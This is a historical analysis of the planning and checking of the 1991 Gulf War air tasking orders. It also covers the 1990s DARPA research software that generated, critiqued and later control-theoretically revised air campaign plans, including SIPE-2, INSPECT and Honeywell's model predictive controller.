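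The F-111 units complained that the targeting cell would telephone a wing directly with a new task without telling the rest of the center. The center then could not arrange tankers and jammers, so the wing had to find its own. The calls also bypassed the staff responsible for noticing when a tanker or jammer already had another task. Unlogged calls left no record at the center, so duty officers could not account for the new mission when they changed others.

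Leland Joe and Dan Gonzales, analysts at the research organization RAND, found similar problems with target information. Some changes came so close to takeoff that crews did not have the pictures they needed to aim precision weapons. Many changes gave a new target without the exact points to hit, and the wings were not equipped to choose them. An intelligence squadron in Riyadh often had to help, sometimes relying on a mapping agency in St. Louis that could take a few hours to supply accurate coordinates.

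Changing a target could also mean changing bombs. The F-16 unit's diary in the GulfLINK archive notes a switch to cluster bombs on the afternoon of January 20. By the second mission of January 21, the unit was loading 2,000-pound bombs again.

The secure telephones that let the cell bypass the center also helped wings catch mistakes. F-111 units called F-15E and F-117 units to ask what those units had already hit, which prevented some repeat attacks on hardened targets. Nobody could have made this check from the order alone, because it listed only planned attacks.

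These comments are fairly strong evidence, although they come from people who had to deal with the changes and include no count of missions that failed as a result. Three groups of crews flying very different aircraft described the same problem within months of the war. Colonel Anthony Tolin, who worked on the plan with Glosson, agreed that late changes were a significant problem for "the people on the end of the whip."

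### Glosson's defense of late changes

Glosson did not consider changes a problem. In a March 1991 interview, he said planners who lost a target to bad weather could either put it into the order two days later or change the next day's order. He thought it was not difficult to send a crew to the target it had planned to attack the night before, as long as the change came early. He saw war as managing chaos and believed that commanders who became too predictable would get people killed.

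He also said that weather caused more changes than anything else. That was true on Day 5, when weather accounted for 395 of the 975 changed sorties, but it is the recorded cause of only 5 percent of changes over the whole war. The true figure may be higher, since Deptula said that every target change had a reason but the planners lacked the time to record them all, but weather would have to account for a large share of the unexplained changes to be the most common cause.

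Tolin argued that a late change could prevent a wasted sortie. If one wing had just destroyed a bunker, sending another wing to bomb it in the morning put crews at risk for nothing. This is a good reason to cancel or redirect a particular mission, but it depends on knowing that the bunker is gone. The cell's record for January 21 shows how unreliable that knowledge could be.

The planners also feared that the war would end too soon, but this does not explain the timing of the changes well. Glosson initially thought that political leaders might stop the air campaign after a few days, so he wanted to hit the most important targets of every kind immediately. A target left for the next order might never be hit. Yet target and timing changes together affected an average of about 141 sorties a day in the first two weeks, when this fear should have been strongest, and about 259 a day over the next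 four weeks.

Another objection in the survey is that few targets were too important to wait for the next order if, as Glosson and Deptula said, keeping the Iraqi military confused and disorganized mattered more than completely destroying each target. Mobile missile launchers were an exception because they moved soon after firing, but the hunt for them accounted for only 553 of the changed sorties. The F-15E crews' rule would have allowed those changes and held back many of the others.

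One of the cell's planners had argued for something similar during the war. He wanted to fly each day's order as planned, leave the next day's alone because crews were already preparing for it, and put anything missed into the order after that. Horner, who knew that Glosson was telephoning the wings, did not think the changes hurt the war effort. The survey could not determine whether late changes wasted more sorties than they saved.

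Glosson and the crews agreed that changes should come early but disagreed about what to do when one came late. The crews have the better case when the target was fixed and nobody had yet hit it. Waiting delayed such an attack by a day or two, while going ahead sent a crew into defended airspace with a rushed plan and sometimes without jammers.

### Looking only for the errors that matter

According to Deptula, the planners tried to find and correct every potential error, even at the last minute, because the campaign might stop at any time. The survey suggests that this was the wrong aim. It argues that errors differ in importance and that planners should concentrate on those that, alone or together, could stop the force from doing something essential.

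This is a sensible rule for deciding what to correct. Every correction takes someone's time and can disturb another mission, so a harmless mistake is often best left alone. The order for January 21 left out escort fighters that the worksheets had assigned to the F-16s. The survey calls this a minor error, and all 24 F-16s still reached their targets. Iraqi fighters seldom came up to fight by then, but against a more active air force, the same omission could have been the worst error in the order.

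The rule is harder to use for deciding what to look for, because a reviewer has to find an error before judging how serious it is. Small faults can also add up, as they did in the largest air strike of the war. On January 19, the coalition sent 72 F-16s against Baghdad and its surroundings in a mission called Package Q. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Package Q* (2015), the order reached the wings so late that some pilots received it after returning tired from the previous day's missions. One wing found that its main target had changed overnight from a suspected nuclear site southeast of Baghdad to three sites in the city center.

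With the new targets, the F-16s would bomb the outskirts first and work inward, so the last to arrive would face defenders who had already been under attack. It was too late to change the sequence. The tankers then reached their release points early and slowed to wait, and some fighters nearly stalled behind them. In one formation of eight, four aircraft turned back because of the tankers, the weather or maintenance faults. The F-4Gs did not accompany the F-16s over the city center, possibly because they were short of fuel or had used up their missiles. Iraqi missiles shot down two F-16s, and both pilots became prisoners.

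The pilots had looked at the plan beforehand, and Major Jeffrey Tice, one of the two who were shot down, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they expected the mission to be easier than it looked on paper. Each problem they knew about was tolerable, and some of the others arose only in flight. The survey concluded that a series of small frictions, none of them necessarily serious, had contributed to the losses. A reviewer looking for dangerous combinations like this one would have to examine the faults that the survey's rule suggests leaving alone.

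A reviewer could more practically start with the entries that many other missions depend on. At 30 seconds a sortie, one person could read the tanker lines, roughly a tenth of the order, in about two hours, then read the much shorter list of jammers and F-4Gs. A reader who listed every package that each of these aircraft had to support would very probably have noticed the double assignment on January 21, but would still have missed the F-16s' outdated target, because tanker and jammer lines don't show that a planner has changed a target in pencil.

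This approach would also have missed the error with the worst consequences. In early February, intelligence indicated that the Iraqis were using the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad as a command post, and within a week it was in the attack plan. Two F-117s each hit it with one bomb in the early hours of February 13. The Iraqis were also using the bunker as a civilian shelter, and the deaths there nearly ended the bombing of strategic targets in the capital. People who worked on the targeting said later that they would never have chosen the bunker if they had known. Such an important target would have been near the top of any reviewer's list, but the reviewer would have checked it against the same intelligence the planners had used.

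## Software that checked air campaign plans, 1994 to 1998

In 1991, the air operations center in Riyadh had software for typing, printing and sending the air tasking order, but people did almost all the judging of whether the plan behind it made sense. Over the next few years, researchers working for the U.S. military tried to move some of that judgment into software. They wrote programs that generated air campaign plans, as well as plan critics, which search a plan for faults and report them to a person. The best-documented plan critic, INSPECT, found mistakes in every plan that its Air Force advisers wrote. Those plans set out the objectives of a whole campaign, and INSPECT did not check the thousands of lines in an air tasking order.

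### The two research programs

The ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative began in the early 1990s and paid for work on AI planning, in which a program works out a set of actions that leads from a known situation to a goal. ARPA was the name of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, from 1993 to 1996, and Rome Laboratory was an Air Force research center in New York State. SRI International, a Californian research institute, built an early prototype, SOCAP, which drafted joint courses of action (outline plans for forces from several services) and displayed them on a color map. Wilkins and Desimone (1993) describe it in *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning*. SRI's *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* covers an experiment that linked SOCAP to the Air Campaign Planning Tool, an editor in which officers wrote their plans.

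DARPA followed this with the JFACC program, named after the air component commander. The program was meant to develop tools to help that commander plan an air campaign, according to *JFACC and Loom* by the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), which also wrote INSPECT. The program's first phase was under way by January 1997 and ended in December 1998, after which DARPA turned to control theory.

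*Multi-Perspective Models of the Air Campaign Planning Process* (Kingston and Lydiard, 1996) describes two planning programs that air staffs already had. One matched aircraft to a ranked target list, and the other suggested five ways to attack each target. Planners could not limit the second program to particular aircraft, so its suggestions could conflict with the first program's assignments or with a general's instructions. This is weak evidence, because the Air Force planners who reviewed the paper's model of the planning process disputed much of it, including its account of these programs.

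### A program that writes the plan

SRI's planner, SIPE-2, starts with a goal and breaks it down level by level until it reaches individual missions. It uses a library of templates called operators. Each operator states which goal it serves, when it applies, and which smaller goals or actions would achieve that goal. Myers (2000), in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, documents a demonstration set on a fictional island. It went roughly like this:

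1. The user sets the goal of air superiority on the first day and adds advice, such as an instruction to break through the enemy's air defenses in a particular sector.
2. SIPE-2 splits the goal in two. Defensive air superiority protects friendly forces and territory, and offensive air superiority opens up enemy airspace.
3. It then refines these into three goals: defend against all threats, breach the enemy's air defenses, and extend air superiority beyond the breach.
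4. For each threatened place, it chooses a form of protection. Fighters can patrol over the place itself, along the border, or near the bases from which an attack would come. Alternatively, the plan can include a strike on the threat before it attacks.
5. For the breach, it selects parts of the air defense network to attack, such as the early-warning radars.
6. At the 17th level of detail, it reaches missions of the kind that an air tasking order contains.

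This took about 30 seconds. The user then reviewed the plan and could change the advice. If the advice changed, SIPE-2 revised only the affected parts of the plan. This is mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program both propose and revise parts of a plan.

Reviewing the plans is the hard part. A version that SRI demonstrated in June 1998 produced plans of about 2,200 nodes, each of which was a goal, a condition or an action. At 30 seconds a node, a person would need about 18 hours to read a plan. SIPE-2's display offered some shortcuts, such as clicking on a node for details or highlighting every node that a piece of advice had influenced. Highlighting helps a user confirm that the program followed the advice, but it is less useful for finding a bad choice in a part of the plan that no advice covered.

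SRI had deliberately left detailed resource needs out of the library, which came from a larger system with a separate scheduling program. Without that program, SIPE-2 could therefore propose more missions than the force had aircraft to fly. Myers suggested adding rough estimates as a "sanity check".

The software's plans were correct only in the sense that they would achieve their goals if every action had the effect that the library predicted. Myers called this notion of correctness "somewhat weak", since unexpected events would occur and the library itself might be wrong. SRI had no realistic simulator to test the plans in, so it built a simple one in which users set how often each kind of action would succeed. DARPA ended the program before SRI could run its planned experiments.

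### Keeping track of assumptions

SRI combined SIPE-2 with other programs that tracked a plan after its approval. They addressed a problem from 1991, when planners changed one mission without updating the others that depended on it.

In the demonstration, SIPE-2 at first assigned no fighters to protect the aircraft carrier *Kennedy* because the intelligence data showed no threat to it. The system recorded the assumption that the ship was unthreatened and set up a monitor, a rule that would respond if the assumption stopped being true. The demonstrator later typed in a report of anti-ship missiles at an airbase within range of the carrier. The monitor triggered a repair, and about a minute later the plan included a fighter patrol over the ship.

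A monitor of this kind might have helped the F-111s that turned back on January 21, 1991, for lack of a tanker after planners changed their target. It would not have prevented the bombing of the Al Firdos bunker. Nobody reported that civilians were sheltering there, so the system would have had no new fact to compare with its assumptions.

The repair software could handle only one problem at a time, which Myers listed as a fault. Repairs that took a minute or a few minutes could have kept up with the average rate of changes in the Gulf War, but changes tend to arrive in bunches. Real repairs would also have had to find the tankers and jammers that SIPE-2 left out.

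The June 1998 demonstration also showed that the planning tools could not easily exchange plans. SIPE-2 produced a plan in under a minute, but the JFACC program's shared plan server took nearly 15 minutes to store it, so the team had to load the plans in advance. The server stored the content of each action as plain text, which a person could read but other software could not interpret, so SRI could not pass its plans through the server to INSPECT. Although the program had funded software to both write and check plans, the only check on the stored plans at its main demonstration was a person looking at them. By the time the program ended, researchers from SRI, ISI and Carnegie Mellon University had begun designing a common plan language to fix this.

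### Choosing what to check

INSPECT depended on a change in how officers wrote their plans. Traditionally, planners listed possible targets, chose some of them, and assigned aircraft and bombs. This could lead them to destroy a bridge early in a campaign that their own army would need later. In the 1990s, the Air Force began to explore an approach called strategies-to-tasks, in which planners start with national goals and break them down into military objectives and then into tasks. Valente, Gil and Swartout, in *INSPECT* (1997), reproduce an Air Force example:

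- National goal: maintain survival
  - National security objective: deter or defeat aggression
    - National military objective: deter or defeat large-scale regional military aggression
      - Campaign objective: attain air superiority
        - Operational objective: suppress the enemy's ability to launch aircraft
          - Operational task: destroy key hardened support facilities at airbases

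The result is a tree in which every task has a stated purpose. That alone would have been an improvement on 1991, when the staff did not record why they had sent two strike packages to new targets on January 21. Software can also examine the tree. The Air Campaign Planning Tool let officers draw and edit such a tree, but it could not find errors in it.

ISI's researchers worked with Checkmate, a group of expert air planners at the Pentagon. They listed six tasks that a checking program might do and asked the planners to choose one that would bring a large benefit and for which the necessary knowledge was available.

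| Option | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rank targets by priority | Rejected: the experts doubted that anyone could put the necessary knowledge into words |
| Judge early on whether the plan is feasible | Not chosen at first; ISI later added a rough version |
| Find inconsistencies that creep in during editing | Chosen immediately |
| Check compliance with the rules of engagement | Rejected: the necessary information was not readily available online |
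| Check compliance with doctrine | Rejected as a potential quagmire |
| Find missing objectives | Not chosen at first; ISI added it later |

The researchers had expected the experts to choose target priorities, since selecting targets is such a large part of an air campaign. Months later, they learned from further interviews that a target's priority comes from the objectives it serves, so the tree would have to record each objective's importance.

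Valente and colleagues do not explain why doctrine looked like a quagmire, but presumably it leaves so much to a commander's judgment that a program enforcing it would start endless arguments. The experts were more confident about consistency. They regularly visited other Air Force groups to help them with the new method, and thought they could put the same advice into a program.

Checking only for consistency was practical, but it missed some of the most serious faults. A consistent plan could include a target that the rules of engagement forbade, so someone still had to check plans against those rules by hand.

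### Turning objectives into something a program can read

Officers using the Air Campaign Planning Tool wrote each objective as an ordinary sentence, such as "Gain air superiority in the western region". Interpreting free text was too hard for INSPECT in the 1990s, but the officers did not want to write very differently from how they usually did.

ISI found that they already wrote in a narrow style. They used fewer than 30 verbs, and each verb took only certain kinds of object. For example, "destroy" nearly always applied to something physical, such as a missile site. ISI turned these habits into a restricted grammar. An objective consisted of a verb and its object, followed by any limits on time, area or resources. "Destroy petroleum distribution facilities before the 15th day of the campaign" would break down like this:

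| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verb | Destroy |
| Object | Petroleum distribution facilities |
| Time limit | Before day 15 |
| Area limit | None |

An editor offered valid ways to finish each sentence as the officer typed. Officers could still write free text, although INSPECT presumably could do much less with it.

Writing the grammar improved the plans before any program checked them. The experts noticed that they often wrote "Conduct operations" as an objective, and decided to ban the phrase because nearly everything in an air campaign is an operation. Valente and colleagues report that other planning tools in both research programs adopted the grammar, and that an Air Force effort to standardize objectives drew on it.

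### The six checks

INSPECT read the finished tree and checked for six main types of problem. *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* (Valente, Blythe and colleagues, 1999) sorted most of them by how much military knowledge they required. The last column below follows that analysis where it applies.

| Problem | What INSPECT looked for | What it needed besides the tree |
|---|---|---|
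| No parent or no child | An objective that serves no higher one, or that nobody has broken down far enough | Nothing |
| Too many parents | An objective linked to so many others that the links may mean "important" rather than "part of" | Nothing |
| Incompatible sequence | Timing limits that contradict each other | Nothing |
| Incoherent decomposition | A child objective that is broader than its parent | Definitions of which objectives include others |
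| Missing tenet | No objective for one of five basic tenets of air power, such as force protection | The list of tenets |
| No adequate aircraft | An objective that needs a kind of mission none of the available aircraft can fly well | The available aircraft and what each can do |

The check for missing tenets comes from doctrine, so the experts did accept a little of what they had rejected. It only tests whether a tenet is present, so it doesn't require interpreting doctrine. The aircraft check covered aircraft types, so on its own it would probably pass a plan whose ten objectives all relied on the same few bombers.

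INSPECT gave the user an ordered list of problems to work through. It graded each one WARNING, CAUTION or NOTE, a scale that pilots already knew. A WARNING needed immediate attention, while a NOTE was not critical. When the user selected a problem, INSPECT showed an explanation and some suggested fixes. ISI's programmers wrote the first explanations by hand and supported them with sources such as doctrine and typical weapon capabilities.

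The experts had asked for these features because they wanted suggestions rather than verdicts, and reasons they could assess for themselves. The reasons also made false alarms less harmful, because officers could more easily dismiss a warning when they could see its basis.

### A small faulty tree

The six objectives below are invented. Tasks are the lowest level of the tree, so they need no children.

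| No. | Objective | Level | Parent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain air superiority in the western region | Campaign objective | Defeat regional aggression | By day 10 |
| 2 | Destroy air defense radars in the western region | Operational objective | 1 | After 3 |
| 3 | Suppress enemy fighter sorties in the western region | Operational objective | 1 | After 2 |
| 4 | Destroy air defense radars in all regions | Task | 2 | None |
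| 5 | Destroy hardened fuel stores at western airbases | Task | 3 | None |
| 6 | Destroy bridges on the northern highway | Task | None | None |

Objectives 2 and 3 must each wait for the other, so neither can start. Objective 4 is broader than objective 2, which it is supposed to help achieve. Objective 6 has no parent, so the plan gives no reason for bombing the bridges. Objective 5 is impossible if no available aircraft can carry a bomb that penetrates concrete. The plan also has no objective for protecting friendly forces.

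An officer who read these six lines carefully would probably notice most of this. But real plans had hundreds or thousands of nodes, and two that contradicted each other could be far apart. A colleague may also have narrowed objective 2 to the western region weeks after the officer wrote objective 4.

If the officer corrected everything and placed the bridges under a new objective, "Isolate enemy forces in the north", INSPECT would flag nothing more about objective 6. But if friendly troops needed to cross those bridges on day 12, the plan would still contain the mistake that strategies-to-tasks was meant to prevent. INSPECT could find the conflict only if someone had added the army's crossing to the tree and written a check that compared the two.

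The plan to strike the Al Firdos bunker would very likely have passed as well. "Destroy military headquarters in Baghdad" has a clear parent and a suitable aircraft, and no check in the table concerns who is inside a building. INSPECT also could not have caught the assignment of the same jammers to two distant packages on January 21, 1991. That conflict arose when the staff gave mission numbers to particular aircraft, and the trees INSPECT read stopped well above that level of detail.

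### Errors in every expert's plan

The experts suggested these checks because they expected novices to make such mistakes. When the experts ran INSPECT on their own plans, it found such problems in every plan. Valente and colleagues describe the errors as unintentional and believe they would have gone unnoticed without INSPECT.

This is good evidence that skilled people overlook simple faults in large plans. The experts knew the method well enough to teach it, and they had chosen the criteria themselves. It is much weaker evidence of INSPECT's usefulness. Neither the 1997 paper nor the 1999 one gives the number of plans, the number of errors in each, or how many of the errors were serious. Some may have been minor paperwork faults, since an attack can be a good idea even if nobody has linked it to a parent objective.

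The papers also don't report what share of real faults INSPECT missed or what share of its warnings were wrong. Measuring the share it missed would have required plans with known faults. For instance, the researchers could have planted 50 errors in a plan and counted how many INSPECT found and how many an officer found in the same time. Without such a test, an officer could not tell how much more checking a plan needed when INSPECT reported no faults.

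ISI demonstrated the tool at a large Air Force exercise in 1998. DARPA's JFACC program then paid to move it into the Joint Defense Planner, which was due to become part of the order-writing system TBMCS, according to *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid* by IKCAP, a research group at ISI.

### Letting officers write the checks

Adding a check to INSPECT required a specialist who understood how the program represented knowledge. ISI therefore built PSMTool, a more general successor that let officers add checks themselves. Users answered a series of questions to classify the new check, and PSMTool then prompted them for any missing military knowledge.

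In one example from Army planning, an officer wanted to check that friendly forces were strong enough for each task in a battle. PSMTool classified this as a comparison of quantities and prompted the officer to define the strength each task required and the strength available. It then ran the check on an existing plan so the officer could look at the results.

ISI tested PSMTool with Army officers at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. Four officers had a day of training and then each tried to add four checks, two with PSMTool and two without it. Half of them used the tool first, to reduce the effect of practice. The officers added more checks, worked faster and made fewer mistakes with the tool. A fifth officer, who had never programmed, watched a demonstration of about 45 minutes and then added two of the checks in a similar time.

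Valente and colleagues called the results preliminary, and five people is a very small sample. The test also measured whether officers could enter a check the researchers had given them, which is easier than deciding which checks a plan needs. Still, it addressed a real weakness of plan critics. A campaign can produce new kinds of mistake within days, as happened with the tanker schedules in 1991, and a staff that has to wait for a programmer to add new checks will still be checking only for older mistakes.

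### Why experts rejected consistent plans

Klein Associates, an Ohio company that studied how experts make decisions, also worked for the planning initiative. Its researchers wanted to know why experienced planners might reject a computer's plan that met all of the computer's criteria. They observed joint military exercises, interviewed planners in depth, and ran a simulation exercise with planning staff at the Pentagon.

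The researchers concluded that the experts judged qualities such as robustness by operational standards rather than computational ones. The Gulf War's first tanker schedule, for example, might well have passed a program's check for conflicts, but it left little room for delays. The planners responded by keeping some tankers in reserve, which a program designed to use every aircraft efficiently would have counted as waste.

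Klein Associates used its findings to write the Bed-Down Critic, named after the military term for deciding which bases aircraft will operate from. It flagged possible problems and vulnerable assumptions while the planner was still working, and summarized aspects of the plan's quality. This is more ambitious than finding contradictions, and success is harder to measure because experts can disagree about whether an assumption is too risky.

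Planners can also disagree about what a good plan is. Rasmussen, Sieck and Smart later interviewed 14 experienced American and British planners for *What Is a Good Plan?* and found fundamental differences between the two groups. The Americans put particular weight on specifying actions so that forces would be synchronized. Software that checked plans against one group's criteria could therefore annoy the other.

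Even describing how planners work was difficult. Kingston and Lydiard based their model of air campaign planning on interviews with four members of Checkmate and two former Air Force staff. Checkmate reviewed the opening pages and called one section "completely wrong". The researchers produced a corrected version, but the episode suggests that plan-checking software based on a few interviews needs careful review.

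### What happens to errors before the final review

Klein Associates also studied how planning teams work. *A Recognitional Planning Model* (Schmitt and Klein, 1999) draws on several years of research in command posts, including a study of air component staffs writing air tasking orders. Most of the other command posts belonged to the Army, Navy or Marine Corps, and the paper combines observations from all of them, so its findings may not all apply to air planning.

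The teams seldom followed the official procedures. Planners usually settled on one course of action early and improved it, although the Army's procedure was to develop several and compare them. Much of what they learned was lost when they handed the plan to the people who would carry it out. Those people often ignored the documents because they did not understand the reasoning behind them. Something similar had happened in Riyadh between the targeting cell and the production division.

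Teams tested their plans by wargaming, working through how a plan might unfold against an enemy's responses. Schmitt and Klein never saw a team reject a course of action at this stage. They thought that flawed plans were unlikely to survive the earlier analysis, and that wargaming was mainly useful as a rehearsal.

Another explanation is that the team may have been slow to recognize a serious flaw because, by the time of the wargame, it had committed to one plan and had little time to write another. The observations fit both explanations, since nobody knew how many flaws the plans contained. INSPECT's results give some reason to doubt that earlier analysis had removed every flaw. Checkmate's experts had presumably reviewed their own plans before they ran the program, and every plan still had errors. But those errors were mostly structural, and a team might well miss a badly placed objective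 yet notice that its plan would lose the battle.

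## DARPA's switch to control theory, 1998 to 2002

After the first phase of the JFACC program, DARPA kept the name but turned to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measuring what it does and correcting it. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The researchers now wanted software that would keep correcting a military plan in this way while the commander watched a few key figures.

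### Why DARPA started again

Colonel Daniel McCorry, the program's manager, and Stephen Morse, its chief technologist, explained in *Bringing Control Theory to C2* (2000) why DARPA ended the old effort in the winter of 1998. They wrote that other military programs were already applying AI planning to the air operations center and its daily order, and that DARPA exists to pay for more radical research. They did not blame any technical failure of the earlier software.

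DARPA gave a more technical motive in its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001). As the military sped up each step of observing, deciding and acting, the decision process as a whole could become unstable. If a staff revised its plan every three hours but crews needed six hours to prepare, each crew would receive a new plan before it had finished preparing for the last one. Or planners might send tankers north to cover a shortage that had moved south by the time the tankers arrived. Control engineers call such repeated overshooting "hunting".

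The program set out to test a new hypothesis, that control theory could greatly improve the effectiveness and efficiency of military operations. McCorry and Morse compared the idea to the F-16's flight control system. Its computers make corrections faster than human reflexes allow, which let engineers design a more agile aircraft and left the pilot free to concentrate on fighting. McCorry and Morse likewise wanted officers to concentrate on "commanding rather than controlling" an operation.

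### Testing a controller against a separate simulation

Each experiment had a controller and a "plant", a term from the chemical industry. The controller was the software that made decisions, and the plant was everything it was trying to influence, including aircraft, targets, weather and the enemy. Because the researchers could not test the controller in a real war, they used a simulation as the plant. The controller sent orders to the simulation, the simulation calculated what happened, and the controller received reports and sent new orders.

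A separate team built each simulation and made sure that only the agreed orders and reports passed between the two programs. A participant's slide, titled *Our Application*, lists 14 groups writing controllers and two groups writing competing simulations. Each of the 28 possible pairs of controller and simulation needed different data.

This separation prevents a controller from cheating, often by accident, by reading the enemy's true position from the simulation's memory. It does much less to show that the controller would work in a war. At this stage, the researchers could specify how the simulation should behave, so both programs could contain the same wrong assumption about, say, how often missiles hit. McCorry and Morse called this control over the simulation a luxury that would have to end. They also told the teams to look for the conditions in which their controllers failed by withholding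 data, adding unexpected enemy actions and making the two programs' assumptions differ.

### Planning for the next revision

Several teams worked on model predictive control, a method that chemical plants already used. Applied to an air campaign, it would go roughly like this:

1. The controller estimates the current situation from the latest reports.
2. It predicts how the next several hours would go under different plans.
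3. It picks the plan with the best predicted result over that whole period.
4. The staff carry out only the first part of the plan.
5. New reports arrive, and the controller starts again from step 1.

A model predictive controller allows for later revisions when it first makes a plan. An ordinary planning program can also revise its plan, but it handles the revision as an interruption. If a reconnaissance aircraft will photograph a bridge at 0200Z, the controller can leave four bombers unassigned until then. It compares the risk of missing an opportunity while the bombers wait with the waste of sending them to a bridge that has already fallen.

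### A penalty for changing the plan

Because each new plan overlaps with the last one, the controller can also measure how much it is changing. McCorry and Morse proposed including this in the calculation, so that the controller would refuse a large change that brought only a modest improvement. They did not give a formula, but a simple one would be:

score = V − λD

V is the expected value of the plan's results, and D measures disruption, or how far the plan departs from the published one. λ (lambda) is the gain in value needed to justify one unit of disruption.

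In this invented example, a new flight time counts as one unit of disruption, a new target as two and a change of bombs as four. λ is 0.1.

| | Published plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, V | 40 | 42 |
| New flight times | 0 | 10 |
| New targets | 0 | 6 |
| Changes of bombs | 0 | 3 |
| Disruption, D | 0 | 10 + 12 + 12 = 34 |
| Penalty, λD | 0 | 3.4 |
| Score | 40 | 38.6 |

The revised plan would achieve 5 percent more, but the controller keeps the published one. It might then find a revision that changes only two targets and raises V to 41.5. After a penalty of 0.4, this revision scores 41.1, so the controller chooses it.

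A rule like this could have prevented many of the late changes that crews complained about in 1991, especially if changes within six hours of takeoff counted several times as much. Glosson and the crews would also have had to settle their disagreement in advance, because someone has to choose λ. If λ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the revised plan in the table scores 40.3 and replaces the published one. That changes nineteen entries in the order, which does not show the value of λ.

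The penalty can also keep a mistake in the plan. Suppose the staff learn that refugees are crossing the bridge that PINTO 21 is due to bomb. If V counts only destroyed targets, canceling the attack lowers V and adds disruption, so the controller would keep the attack. Corrections of this kind have to be fixed rules that the software cannot weigh against anything else.

### A controller for a single task

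*Model Predictive Risk Control of Military Operations* (Jelinek, 2002) describes a controller that Honeywell Laboratories built for the program. In the main example, a commander wants to destroy 11 surface-to-air missile sites within 36 hours, with at least a 95 percent chance of success. There is also one decoy site. Each mission takes six hours, so there is time for six missions.

The user enters an estimate of how deadly each side's weapons are: 0.2 for the missile sites and 0.9 for the attacking aircraft. The controller then calculates the smallest force that should be enough. It recommends seven aircraft and predicts that slightly fewer than three will be lost. The most likely result of the first mission is that five aircraft and four missile sites remain. A planner can roughly check this by hand, since 11 × 0.2 is about two aircraft lost and 7 × 0.9 is about six sites destroyed.

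After each mission, the controller repeats the calculation with the latest damage reports. In one simulated battle, the first mission lost more aircraft than expected, so the controller requested two extra aircraft for the second. In another, the attack went well and the controller withdrew some of the surviving aircraft.

Honeywell tested the effect of a wrong estimate by the user. With the right figures, the attackers won 99 of 100 simulated battles and missed the deadline in the other. When the user entered 0.1 for the missiles instead of 0.2, they won 93, ran out of time in six and lost one in the fighting. Jelinek calculated that without the controller, they would have lost an average of 17 battles in 100 with the same error. This is decent evidence that repeated correction can partly make up for a bad estimate, at least in a simulation with simple rules. The correction works because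 the error leads to extra losses, which appear in the reports. The reports might not reveal that a "missile site" was really a civilian radar station, because the battle could still go as predicted.

The controller also did not cover a large part of the air tasking order. It counted missions in sequence but did not assign them times, and Jelinek wrote that the team had not yet worked on scheduling. It could therefore recommend seven aircraft for one task and five for another without checking whether both tasks needed the same jammers at 0315Z.

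Checking the inputs would also be a lot of work. Jelinek expected a typical operations center to handle hundreds of tasks a day, each with its own model that the staff would run once and throw away. The example has at least four figures that a reviewer might want to confirm: the number of sites, the number of decoys and the two estimates of deadliness. At 30 seconds per figure, checking these four figures for 300 such tasks would take one person ten hours.

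### What the commander would see

*The DARPA JFACC program* (Heise and Morse, 2000) lists several ways to use the research. In the most ambitious, the software would run operations by itself, while in the least ambitious it would only show people how sensitive the results were to particular choices. In between, it would predict events and track what happened.

A controller that predicts the battle can calculate the difference between what it expected and what it observes, which engineers call a residual. McCorry and Morse wanted the software to alert the commander when residuals became large and stayed in the same direction. The second condition matters because large residuals can occur by chance. If an alert went off for every sortie result that chance alone would produce one time in 100, a day of 2,900 sorties would produce about 29 false alarms.

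An alert of this kind might have revealed that the targeting cell had wrongly recorded an F-16 raid on H2 airfield for January 21, 1991, but only if the software had received the wing's own report. Alerts come after crews have begun to fly, so they can limit the damage from a bad order but cannot replace a check before takeoff.

Other teams worked on summaries for each level of command. Reports about individual aircraft would normally stay at the lowest level, and only a significant surprise would reach the top, in terms that senior officers used themselves. One team had reduced the amount of data by a factor of 10 to 100 on its test problems. If the same were possible for an order of 2,900 sorties, a reviewer would have 29 to 290 items to read, which would take about 15 minutes to two and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

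A summary can leave out a fault in the order. A summary of the January 21, 1991 order might have correctly stated that both strike packages had jammers without showing that they were the same jammers. McCorry and Morse called the broader problem hierarchical inconsistency. Software loses information when it summarizes reports for senior officers, and it has to fill in details when it turns their decisions into orders, so different levels of command can end up with different understandings of the same battle. McCorry and Morse assigned the program's system architect to find where this could happen and suggest tests for it.

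The third proposal was a chart of how the outcome varies with a few choices. One team simulated a battle using rules borrowed from insects, which coordinate by leaving chemical trails. It varied the friendly side's level of air defense suppression and the enemy's level of air defense, then plotted how many enemy forces ended up in friendly territory. The results improved steeply when suppression passed 30 percent, presumably of the friendly air effort, and only modestly after that. McCorry and Morse thought this clearly showed that a commander should stay above 30 percent but could choose any level beyond it.

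A commander could never find such a threshold by reading the order, which describes only one plan, while the chart compares many. A commander about to approve 25 percent would have learned something important from the chart. But the threshold is a preliminary result from one simulation, and a small change in the simulation's assumptions might move it to 20 or 40 percent.

### Who decides what a bomber is worth

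McCorry and Morse listed the obstacles to turning this research into a working system, starting with the controllers' objective. Many of the controllers maximized the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft and other assets lost. The researchers assumed these values existed. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to supply them, and McCorry and Morse did not know who that should be or how that person would turn a commander's intentions into numbers.

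Small differences in the values can reverse a decision. Suppose an attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying a bridge and a 20 percent chance of losing a bomber. If the bridge is worth 6 and the bomber 20, the expected result is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8, so the controller recommends the attack. If the bomber is worth 25, the result is −0.2, and the controller rejects it. No general could say with confidence whether a bomber is worth 20 or 25. This basic objective also has no term for civilians, so a controller using it would have scored an attack on the Al Firdos bunker the same even if someone had reported that families were sheltering there.

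The teams tried several ways to avoid the problem. One team developed "ordinal games", in which a commander only has to rank possible outcomes, not score them. In another approach, the commander describes the desired end state, and the software compares plans by their chance of reaching it.

Jelinek argued that it was unfair to ask a field commander how many bombers an enemy air base was worth, because the answer depends on the wider war. Honeywell's controller therefore used no target values. Senior officers would instead set each task's deadline, required chance of success and acceptable losses. These are much easier for an officer to discuss, but they bring in values indirectly. If two tasks compete for the same aircraft, a task that requires a 95 percent chance of success has a stronger claim than one that requires 80 percent. Jelinek accepted that any model of this kind would eventually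 have to value resources, and wanted the higher levels of command to set those values.

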